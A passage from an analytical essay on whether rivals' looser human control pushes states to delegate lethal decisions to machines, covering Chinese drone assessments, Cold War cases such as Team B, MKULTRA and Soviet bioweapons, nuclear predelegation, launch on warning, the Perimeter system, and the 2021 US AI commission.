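| Procurement | Requests for operator stations, radio links or software that picks targets | Prototypes may never enter service, and secret purchases stay hidden |
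| Crews | How many operators a unit has for each drone | One operator may approve every attack, or merely watch |
| Accidents and tests | What went wrong, and whether anyone slowed the programme | A secretive state can look safe because it publishes nothing |
| Release authority | Which rank may permit an attack, according to manuals or training | Commanders can give permission in advance |
| Software settings | Almost nothing | One update can remove a human step from every drone in a fleet |

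A physical inspection would help with some weapons. A weapon with no radio link cannot wait for approval after launch, so inspectors could tell from its hardware alone that nobody can intervene. They could conclude much less from finding a link, because the software may act without waiting for an answer.

Analysts would also have to consider how their own side's actions change the behaviour they are measuring. Noon and Bassler recommend that the United States study how to attack the PLA's centralised command networks. This is sensible military advice, and it follows Marshall's approach of exploiting a rival's habits. But if the PLA expects to lose contact with its drones, it has a reason to let them attack without human control. Washington could then mistake a reaction to American plans for proof that China had never cared about such control.

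Analysts in Beijing attempting the same exercise have been losing some of their evidence about the United States. In June, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that workforce cuts had reduced the oversight capacity of the Pentagon's operational testing office. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Two months later, the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Officials said the cuts to the testing office would save money, while critics expected costly mistakes.

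Another visible sign is a memorandum from the Department of War, a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts all the Pentagon's uncrewed and autonomous programmes under one manager, calls drones and autonomous systems "the most consequential battlefield innovation of this generation" and demands speed.

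The testing cuts are evidence of weaker oversight before weapons enter service. They are much weaker evidence about the American threshold for delegating to machines, since an office can lose its testers while operators still have to approve every shot. Having a single manager for drones does not imply looser control either, because that person could impose one strict standard as easily as remove several. A Chinese analyst could easily conclude from these facts that the United States no longer minds accidents, but that would go beyond the evidence, just as an American would by inferring China's rules from its procurement list.

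### How far the evidence can go

A made-up example shows how much depends on the analysts' starting assumptions. Suppose they put the chance that China would let its drones find new targets in a war at 20 percent. They then watch an exercise in which Chinese drones keep attacking after jamming cuts their links. They believe that a loosely controlled force would behave this way 80 percent of the time. A strictly controlled one would do so 40 percent of the time, because its drones might be attacking targets that operators had already chosen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a new estimate of

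(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33, or 33 percent.

In the first version of the two-state game, a government cuts its own human control once it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to do the same. The exercise would therefore be enough to change its policy. But if the analysts think a strictly controlled force would look like this 70 percent of the time, their estimate rises only to 22 percent and the policy stays the same. The two estimates use the same observations of the drones and differ only in what the analysts assume a careful Chinese force would look like. Mirror imaging or a belief in Chinese recklessness affects the estimate through that assumption.

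If the drones break off their attacks instead, the analysts' estimate of the chance that the force is loose falls from 20 to 8 percent, since on the original figures they expect drones to break off in 60 percent of exercises by a strict force and 20 percent of those by a loose one. But a loose force may use its wartime settings only in war. If the analysts think this would make its drones break off in half of exercises, their estimate falls only to 17 percent, so a careful rival will find it hard to prove that it is careful. The same suspicion ought to make them less alarmed by drones that keep attacking, which would now raise their estimate only to 24 percent.

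A net assessment can identify weapons that cannot wait for human approval, show where a rival's geography or organisation gives it reasons to delegate, and suggest what might change the rival's mind. It can also show when an official has inferred that a rival is reckless from evidence that fits his own side equally well. But for most weapons with a working radio link, it can give only a range of plausible thresholds for delegation, which may be wide enough to include the threshold of the analyst's own country.

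Even perfect access to a rival's files might not reveal its wartime threshold, because its leaders may not have set one. Chinese leaders may not have decided what they would permit if a war over Taiwan went badly, and American leaders may not have either. The US Navy's peacetime officers were presumably sincere in opposing unrestricted submarine warfare, but the Navy adopted it after Pearl Harbor.

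Analysts seldom get to check their judgements against what the rival actually thought. Marshall's office got that chance as the Cold War ended, when it sponsored interviews with former Soviet officials by John Hines and his colleagues. By then, American governments had spent decades buying weapons based on analysts' guesses.

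## Cold War programmes justified by a rival's supposed lack of restraint

The best known of those guesses was the American intelligence agencies' forecast in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready to fire by 1961 or 1962. In the autumn of 1961, by which time satellites had photographed the launch sites, the Soviet Union had about four, and the "missile gap" favoured the United States.

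Counting can correct a mistake like that. When officials say a less constrained rival will force them to loosen human control, they are claiming a gap in restraint, which is much harder to check. Three Cold War programmes left enough evidence to show whether believing a rival was less restrained changed policy. None involved letting machines decide, so they can only show how governments behave when they think a rival has fewer scruples.

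### Team B and the nuclear war plan of 1980

In 1976 CIA director George Bush gave secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces to Team B, a panel of outsiders led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war "could be fought and won". Pipes made the argument publicly in a July 1977 magazine article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". That October he told students that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982, as The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported.

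A member of Team B later explained its reasoning to WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster. If nuclear weapons serve only to deter, then beyond some point more of them are useless. The Soviet Union had drawn level with the United States by 1969, yet it went on developing new missiles, including one with ten warheads. Team B inferred that the Soviet Union was preparing to win a war, and that its leaders would accept a danger that most Americans thought insane.

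The official estimate of December 1976 shared Team B's view that Soviet military doctrine considered a nuclear war winnable, although the State Department's analysts would not describe Soviet aims that way. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, accepted some of the panel's criticisms of the CIA but found that the panel reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror imaging and other faults in American assessments.

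The Soviet officers and officials whom John Hines interviewed for the Office of Net Assessment described leaders who were far more frightened. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) presents the interviews, and Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), compares them with what Americans believed at the time.

In 1968 the main Soviet missile institute presented modelling in which the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In 1972 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, attended an exercise that simulated an American attack killing 80 million Soviet citizens. According to General Andrian Danilevich, when officers asked Brezhnev to press a button to retaliate, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part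 in another nuclear exercise. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled wars for the General Staff, said that the General Staff had no working definition of victory and that the Soviet Union maintained its official belief in victory for ideological reasons.

Pipes was right that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and that they built shelters and stored food for a nuclear war. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, seems to have favoured striking first, and the military never entirely gave up the option of doing so if it saw an American attack coming. Team B was also right to ask why the Soviets kept building missiles, but Hines attributes the stream of new ones mainly to the Soviet arms industry. In 1969 the leadership met to choose between two competing missiles and ended up building both. Dmitry Ustinov, who had long overseen the industry, rejected a proposal to cut the number of missile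 types because he worried about unemployment.

This evidence has weaknesses. The officials were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier, Hines could not get useful archival documents for the years after 1960, and much of the testimony survives only in his notes. He was also not neutral, since he had fought inside the Pentagon in the 1980s against analysts who shared Team B's views, and had mostly lost. Andrew Marshall, whose office paid for the study, was not persuaded that the arms industry had determined the size of Soviet forces (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). But the interviews agree on the main point with lectures from the Soviet General Staff's academy in the mid-1970s, which also show little confidence in winning.

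Soviet planners made a similar mistake about the Americans. Almost everyone Hines interviewed had thought that the United States was preparing to strike first, partly because of how it built its missile silos. Soviet tests had shown that a ground-level explosion could disable a missile in its silo from as far as a kilometre away, and the General Staff assumed that American scientists knew this too. Yet satellite photographs showed that American silos were rather close together and had fairly thin covers. The General Staff concluded that the Americans did not expect those missiles to survive an attack and must intend to fire them first. In fact, the two countries used different standards for what counted as destroying a silo. Each seems to have assumed that the other used its own, and this mirror imaging made the United States look more reckless than it was.

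The American policy most often linked to Team B is Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which Jimmy Carter signed on 25 July 1980. *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980) called for a "countervailing strategy", with forces and plans flexible enough to pursue whatever aims the president chose during a nuclear war. The first American response would mainly target Soviet forces and command posts, and the military had to be able to find and strike new targets as the war went on.

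The Team B member told WGBH that Carter's administration rejected the panel's view, reached much the same conclusion in its own study, and issued PD-59 on that basis. Declassified papers support part of this account. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) includes a Pentagon review from November 1978 that found the Soviets had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war". The architects of the new policy concluded that American plans should threaten Soviet forces and command posts, to remove any Soviet hope of military success.

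The same papers contain a better explanation for most of the directive. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, complained that most of the options in the existing war plan were massive. Richard Nixon had ordered more limited options in January 1974, almost three years before Team B reported. Brzezinski argued that all-out nuclear war became more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight, and new reconnaissance systems promised to make smaller attacks practical. These reasons held whether or not Soviet leaders expected to win. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, who helped write PD-59, told Hines he thought that Soviet civilian leaders did not believe they could win and that their generals did not really expect the country to survive.

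The image of a fearless Soviet Union was also useful in Washington. A senior strategist who had worked on the official estimates admitted to Hines that he and others had promoted it partly out of frustration, to embarrass Americans who refused to think about having to fight a nuclear war. Hines argues that such people attributed to the Soviets the strategy they wanted the United States to have. A claim about a rival's lack of restraint can therefore be a disguised argument about one's own country, and intelligence on the rival may do little to settle that argument.

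PD-59 left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president and aimed to give him more choices, but it weakened oversight in two ways. First, it required an option to launch vulnerable missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave very little time to check whether the warning was false. Two White House aides considered this "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Brown wanted it. Second, Brzezinski kept the State Department out of the drafting because he thought nuclear targeting was the Pentagon's business, not because of Soviet recklessness. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, learned about the directive from the newspapers.

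This let him avoid hearing from Marshall Shulman, Muskie's adviser on Soviet affairs. Shulman wrote afterwards that American military writings could easily convince a Soviet reader that the United States believed in fighting limited nuclear wars. He asked whether an "imitative response" might make the problem worse, even if the Soviets did have a concept of victory.

Carter would probably have signed a directive demanding more options even without the belief that the Soviets expected to win, though perhaps with less emphasis on Soviet command posts. Hines suspects PD-59 was unnecessary because it was meant to intimidate "a bear that was already caged". He also thinks the arms race would have gone much the same way if American analysts had understood Soviet leaders perfectly, since the Soviet arsenal was dangerous whatever those leaders intended.

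### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and others in signing a convention that bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought Nixon was lying and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

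Alibek joined the programme only in 1975, so he is a better witness to what its staff believed than to why the leadership had expanded it. The leaders may have had their own reasons to suspect the United States. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. If so, Washington spent years encouraging Moscow to doubt American restraint. It is unclear whether anyone in the Soviet leadership acted on these reports.

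The Soviet suspicion that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme was wrong, but it had some basis. The United States had ended the programme, but the CIA disobeyed Nixon and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee revealed in 1975. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and saw no sign of a weapons programme. He says this changed his mind, and he soon left his post.

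By then the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman quotes a secret letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev on 15 May 1990. Zaikov wrote that three military institutes had developed biological weapons since the 1950s and that twelve civilian organisations joined them in 1971. Much of the later work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

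Soviet military biologists had never faced much independent review, so it is hard to say that the Soviet Union reduced oversight. But it evaded a new check by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the secrecy made accidents worse. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

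The expansion came two years after Nixon's announcement. Soviet leaders may have been reacting to a supposed American deception, but the ambitions of Soviet scientists explain the timing at least as well. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov lobbied the leadership to apply the new molecular biology to weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political persecution, and military money offered a way to catch up.

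Ovchinnikov's argument also held whether or not the Americans were honest. If they were cheating, the Soviet Union had to keep pace, and if they were not, it could have a weapon that its main rival had given up. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the two-state game. The Soviet programme would therefore almost certainly have continued even if its leaders had trusted Nixon, and much of the expansion would probably have happened too. The belief that the Americans were cheating may have mattered more to doctors and biologists like Alibek, because it gave them a reason to think they were defending their country.

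### MKULTRA

On 10 April 1953 Allen Dulles, the new director of the CIA, gave a speech to Princeton graduates about Soviet "brain warfare". He complained that the West was at a disadvantage because it had "no human guinea pigs" on whom to try such techniques. Three days later he approved MKULTRA, a secret research programme on controlling human behaviour with drugs, hypnosis and other methods.

His fear had some basis. In 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of Hungary's Catholic Church, confessed to treason at his trial in an oddly mechanical way. American airmen captured in Korea had confessed to dropping germ bombs. To many in the CIA, it looked as though communist governments had learned to control people's minds and had not hesitated to experiment on prisoners.

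Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two Cornell doctors who studied communist interrogation for the CIA, reported in 1956 that Soviet and Chinese interrogators relied on isolation, exhaustion, hunger and prolonged questioning. These were old police methods, and Hinkle and Wolff found no evidence that drugs or hypnosis played a significant part. The CIA was right that the communist governments were brutal to prisoners, but wrong to think that this lack of restraint had given them a scientific lead.

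MKULTRA nevertheless grew to 149 subprojects at some 80 institutions, as the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, told the Senate in 1977. In some subprojects, officers gave people LSD without telling them. One victim, the Army biological weapons scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after CIA officers put the drug in his drink.

This is the clearest of the three cases of reduced oversight. The Senate committee chaired by Frank Church published much of the surviving evidence in 1976, including a proposal that Richard Helms, a senior CIA officer, sent to Dulles on 3 April 1953. Helms wanted to let the agency's technical staff spend up to 6 percent of their research budget on MKULTRA without the usual contracts and financial controls, and Dulles agreed. Helms's main argument was that reputable scientists would not sign papers connecting them with such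 work. In 1957 the CIA's inspector general warned that the agency had to conceal these activities from the American public as well as from enemies, because people would consider them "unethical and illicit".

Fear of the Soviets helped to justify the programme, but the CIA waived its rules mainly to hide it from Americans. The agency also wanted to use the drugs itself. American intelligence officers had tested truth drugs during the Second World War, and the CIA had begun two similar projects, BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE, by 1951. The Church committee concluded that the original defensive purpose soon became secondary to finding ways to extract information from people and control them.

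The CIA kept experimenting on unwitting people for seven years after Hinkle and Wolff's report, which suggests that belief in a Soviet lead was not the main cause. Without that belief, the agency would probably still have looked for a truth drug, though Dulles might have found it harder to approve testing on such a scale. Nobody can be very sure, because Helms had most of the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973.

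Helms's statements in 1964 suggest that the Soviet threat had become a convenient argument. He warned the CIA's director that without realistic testing the agency was "less capable of staying up with Soviet advances in this field". But the same year he told the Warren Commission, which was investigating President Kennedy's assassination, that Soviet research on drugs that affect behaviour had consistently lagged five years behind the West.

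Helms was trying, unsuccessfully, to revive the tests on unwitting people, which the CIA had suspended after a 1963 review by its inspector general, John Earman. Earman had objected that the tests were ethically and legally dubious and that exposure would badly damage the agency, and none of those objections depended on what the Soviets were doing.

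## Who could launch nuclear weapons without the leader's order

PD-59 left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president, but since the 1950s secret orders had allowed a few American commanders to make that decision without him. The Soviet Union later built a system that could pass the decision to a few officers in a bunker, and it considered a version that would not need the officers. This is the closest historical parallel to letting machines make lethal decisions because time is short.

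Both countries feared a sudden strike on their leaders. If only the president can order a launch, an enemy might be tempted to attack in the hope of killing him before he can retaliate. A government can reduce that temptation by authorizing commanders in advance to launch (predelegation), by firing before the enemy's warheads land, or by having machines send the order. But each of these measures could also start a war by accident. A general who loses contact with Washington may wrongly think the president is dead, and a radar may show missiles that do not exist. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because leaders want weapons that always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise.

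### Eisenhower's instructions

In late 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled long-range bombers and missiles. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces these steps through declassified records.

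Commanders could use nuclear weapons almost automatically only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as approaching bombers or a submarine about to fire. In other cases, according to the National Security Archive, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president that did not endanger his command. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory if the Soviet Union had attacked the United States and he could not reach the president. A commander overseas who faced a catastrophic defeat could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but could not use them against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

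Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the overseas attack could be nuclear or non-nuclear. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the American commander there could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority would have ended as soon as he could reach the president again.

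Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself because he worried that a loose phrase might start a war. In June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and they would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else.

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, although his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The instructions therefore applied during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson renew the instructions, and Johnson did. During that year's election campaign,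 Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

In October 1968 President Johnson tightened the orders that applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible and a conventional response to a conventional attack, according to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*.

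This change fits poorly with the claim that a threatening rival makes a state loosen control, because Johnson restricted his commanders while the Soviet arsenal was growing. Burr thinks he did so partly because of that growth. The United States could no longer expect an attack to destroy the Soviet forces, so an unnecessarily large one might bring a devastating reply. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that American predelegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s. Whether any of it survives is not public.

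### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning, one of the options in PD-59, means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The leader still gives the order, so this formally delegates nothing, but he has to trust the sensor data.

American officials became interested in firing on warning because they feared that Soviet missiles would destroy their Minuteman missiles in the silos. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command thought it was "the best military answer" to one type of Soviet attack, but "politically unacceptable". It became an option in the war plan in October 1979. The National Security Archive (2019) has published many of the records.

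By the 1970s, satellites could give nearly 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would be high in the air about seven minutes after the president's decision. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas thought it would take about 15 minutes to send the order and launch, including 11 for the launch crews. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, said crews needed three minutes at most.

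Soviet satellites also gave about 30 minutes' warning, but General Varfolomei Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the military waited for radar to confirm an attack, which left about 14 minutes before impact. An order then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and preparing the missiles took about a minute.

The time to decide became much shorter when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Washington said the missiles could not reach Moscow. General Yesin, who worked on Soviet medium-range missiles, said in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that he believed they could get there in six to eight minutes. He thought this would leave the Soviet leader about two minutes to decide, although leaders had needed at least three or four in exercises.

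| Attack | Minutes of warning or flight | Minutes to launch after a decision | Minutes left to check and decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missiles against the United States, 1970s | Nearly 30 | 7 to 15 | About 15 to 23 |
| American long-range missiles against the Soviet Union, 1980s | 14 after radar confirmation | Just over 1 | Almost 13 |
| Pershing II against Moscow, as Yesin saw it | 6 to 8 | About 3 | About 2, allowing for detection |
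| Soviet submarine missiles against American command posts, 1981 estimate | 3.5 | Not given | Too few to finish the process |

These figures come from different studies and memories, so they are only a rough guide. But they show that a leader's approval can become almost a formality even if no rule changes. A 1978 Pentagon study objected that a president could decide in a few minutes to retaliate but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

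Warning systems also produced false reports. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued for removing the new option from the war plan because the sensors were "just not good enough". On 9 November that year, American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, they had an independent way to check the computer and enough time to use it.

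American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to think they might launch on warning, whether or not they would. At a 1975 meeting Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". In his 1981 nuclear directive, Ronald Reagan ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning but aimed to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty". This may have helped deter an attack, but it also encouraged the Soviets to believe that American control was looser than it was.

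### Perimeter

Soviet engineers looked for a way to retaliate even after an attack had killed the leadership. Their answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Blair's account and later ones broadly agree on how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff switched the system on. Its message carried part of the unlock codes that normally stopped lower ranks from launching missiles.
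2. Sensors looked for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. Other equipment checked whether contact with the General Staff had broken off.
3. A few duty officers sat in a deep bunker. If the system was on, contact was lost and the sensors showed nuclear explosions, they could order retaliation.
4. Command rockets then took off from protected launchers and flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch orders.
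5. The nuclear missiles that had survived fired without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested part of this chain on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket, which took off and relayed it to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, but at first saw nothing remarkable in them.

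Sources disagree mainly about the role of the people in the bunker. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* gives the officers a more important role. Daily Kos (2009), which appears to retell Hoffman's account, lists the three conditions the officers had to check. It adds that Soviet planners drew up a version without any officers but dropped it as too risky.

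One of Hoffman's main sources was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had spent his career working on the command of nuclear forces. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, and the officers there were responsible for deciding whether to launch.

The men Hines interviewed contradicted one another. In December 1992 Korobushin said that a system already in place could launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, and that it was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it was never built. Two senior officials had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeev did so on Korobushin's advice.

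General Danilevich supported Surikov. He said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were "too dangerous and unreliable", as Burr and Savranskaya report. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party official who worked on missiles, gave an account closer to Korobushin's. As Rijmenants (2010) summarises it, the sensors could trigger the command rockets only after leaders had released a block.

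The Soviets probably rejected full automation. Yarynich had seen the bunkers, and Surikov had little reason to invent the failure of his own design. Korobushin and Kataev may have been describing the real system's sensors and leaving out the officers. But this evidence is mostly testimony from memory, and it cannot establish how much freedom the officers had. If all three conditions appeared to be met, the officers had little to judge except whether the instruments were right. That judgment could still have mattered a good deal, since RAND lists a false signal to the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war involving Russia.

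Perimeter may also have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Yarynich and another Soviet expert, Zheleznyakov, said it was meant to restrain their own leaders, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on, delegating the launch decision to officers in a bunker, and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. He would then be under less pressure to launch on warning and could have more time to decide.

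### Rivalry and locks

Rivalry clearly pushed both countries to delegate, but they were responding mainly to the speed and accuracy of each other's weapons. There is little sign that either copied the other's looser control, and it would have been hard to do so knowingly because both kept their arrangements secret. Eisenhower's instructions became public only in the early 1980s, and Perimeter in the early 1990s. Yarynich later called the secrecy about Perimeter utter stupidity, since a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it.

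Korobushin's testimony is a partial exception. He said that American flying command posts could order launches with a recording of the president's voice, and that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system". If he was right about the motive, the Soviets were imitating the Americans. They may have misunderstood the American system, in which the main command plane carried a general who could give the order.

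Both countries also added locks while they were spreading authority. A permissive action link is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. The Soviet General Staff held the unlock codes for Soviet missiles. Akhromeev told Hines in 1991 that the General Staff had worked since the early 1970s for absolute control to prevent unauthorised use. The interview appears in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*.

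These locks restrained junior officers much more than senior ones. Blair wrote that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for a full attack, so a president could not physically prevent one by refusing to order it. American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War. Blair also claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

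Still, as far as the evidence shows, both countries kept a human at the last step, though not always the leader. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Where AI weapons differ

This restraint may not carry over to drones, partly because there are so many more of them. Eisenhower could insist that a handful of commanders understood his instructions in the same way, but no president could do that with the operators of 100,000 drones. Even in the 1950s, the United States delegated most freely where its weapons were numerous and time was short. It planned to use thousands of nuclear air defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Eisenhower considered advance authority to use nuclear weapons against military targets far from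 civilians "a very much less serious matter", and many officers might say the same about a drone that attacks only tanks.

Decisions about drones also come up far more often than nuclear ones. Suppose a human or machine wrongly decides to attack once in every 10,000 decisions. A nuclear command that faces ten serious alarms a year would average one such mistake every thousand years, while a drone force that makes a thousand decisions a day would average one every ten days. A leader can reserve nuclear decisions for himself, but he cannot make a thousand drone decisions a day.

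The harm a mistake would cause differs just as much. In the two-state game, c is enormous for a mistaken nuclear launch, so a state has good reason to keep a human in charge even if its rival does not. For a drone that might destroy the wrong truck, c may be low enough that a small military advantage outweighs it.

Changes in control are also easier to hide in software than in nuclear systems, though nuclear changes could be hard to detect too. Satellites could not see Eisenhower's instructions, and American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter without at first understanding it. But Perimeter required bunkers, radio stations, special rockets and years of work, which foreign intelligence could detect, while changing a setting in a drone's software leaves no such traces.

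## How arguments about rivals have changed American rules

Officials who change a rule usually have to explain the change to somebody, whereas outsiders may never notice a change in a drone's software. The United States publishes more of these explanations than China or Russia does, so it is the best place to test the fourth premise, that believing a rival has looser control leads a state to loosen its own.

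Three questions are useful for each American decision: whether officials cited a rival, if so whether they cited its strength and speed or its looser human control, and which rule changed. The second question matters because an admiral who wants more drones to offset China's larger fleet would want them even if a Chinese officer approved every shot.

### The 2021 commission's case against a ban

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work as vice chairman. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, concluded that properly tested autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war if a human authorised their use. The commission thought existing Pentagon procedures could ensure this. It saw "little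 evidence" that American competitors had equally rigorous procedures and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

This comes close to citing a rival's looser control, but the commission was writing more about design, testing and lawful use than about who approves a shot. It was careful to say only that there was little evidence that China tests its weapons rigorously. That doesn't show that China fails to test them rigorously, especially since China publishes so little.

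The commission used the supposed difference mainly to argue against a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, it wrote that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", and that a ban would therefore deny these weapons to the United States and its allies without affecting their adversaries. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* quoted the draft report's further argument that a ban would put no political pressure on the states most likely to misuse such weapons.

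Other arguments did not depend on rivals being unscrupulous. According to BBC News' *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, the commission expected AI to "compress decision time frames" until humans alone could not respond quickly enough. Robert Work also hoped that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and said there was a moral imperative to find out whether they would.

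Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* noted that the commission also worried that adversaries might interpret their existing legal obligations differently. That worry is arguably a reason to want a treaty, which could spell out those obligations. But a treaty would not help if the adversaries cheated, and the commission said that nobody could yet verify limits on AI weapons.

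On nuclear weapons, the commission's doubts about rivals led it to recommend restraint. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Nobody could verify these promises either, but the commission thought they might still help. It described a prisoner's dilemma in which countries would have less incentive to automate nuclear command if they were confident that others had not. In a footnote it admitted that a promise would probably not sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out launch orders, a worry close to Work's 2015 hypothesis about authoritarian governments.

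The commission's recommendations were not binding. The United States already opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did not loosen its rules on them in response to the report. The clearest change after the report was a firmer public commitment to human control. The commission had asked for the nuclear declaration to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, and the 2022 review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

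### Replicator and China's numbers

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme on 28 August 2023. She wanted to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

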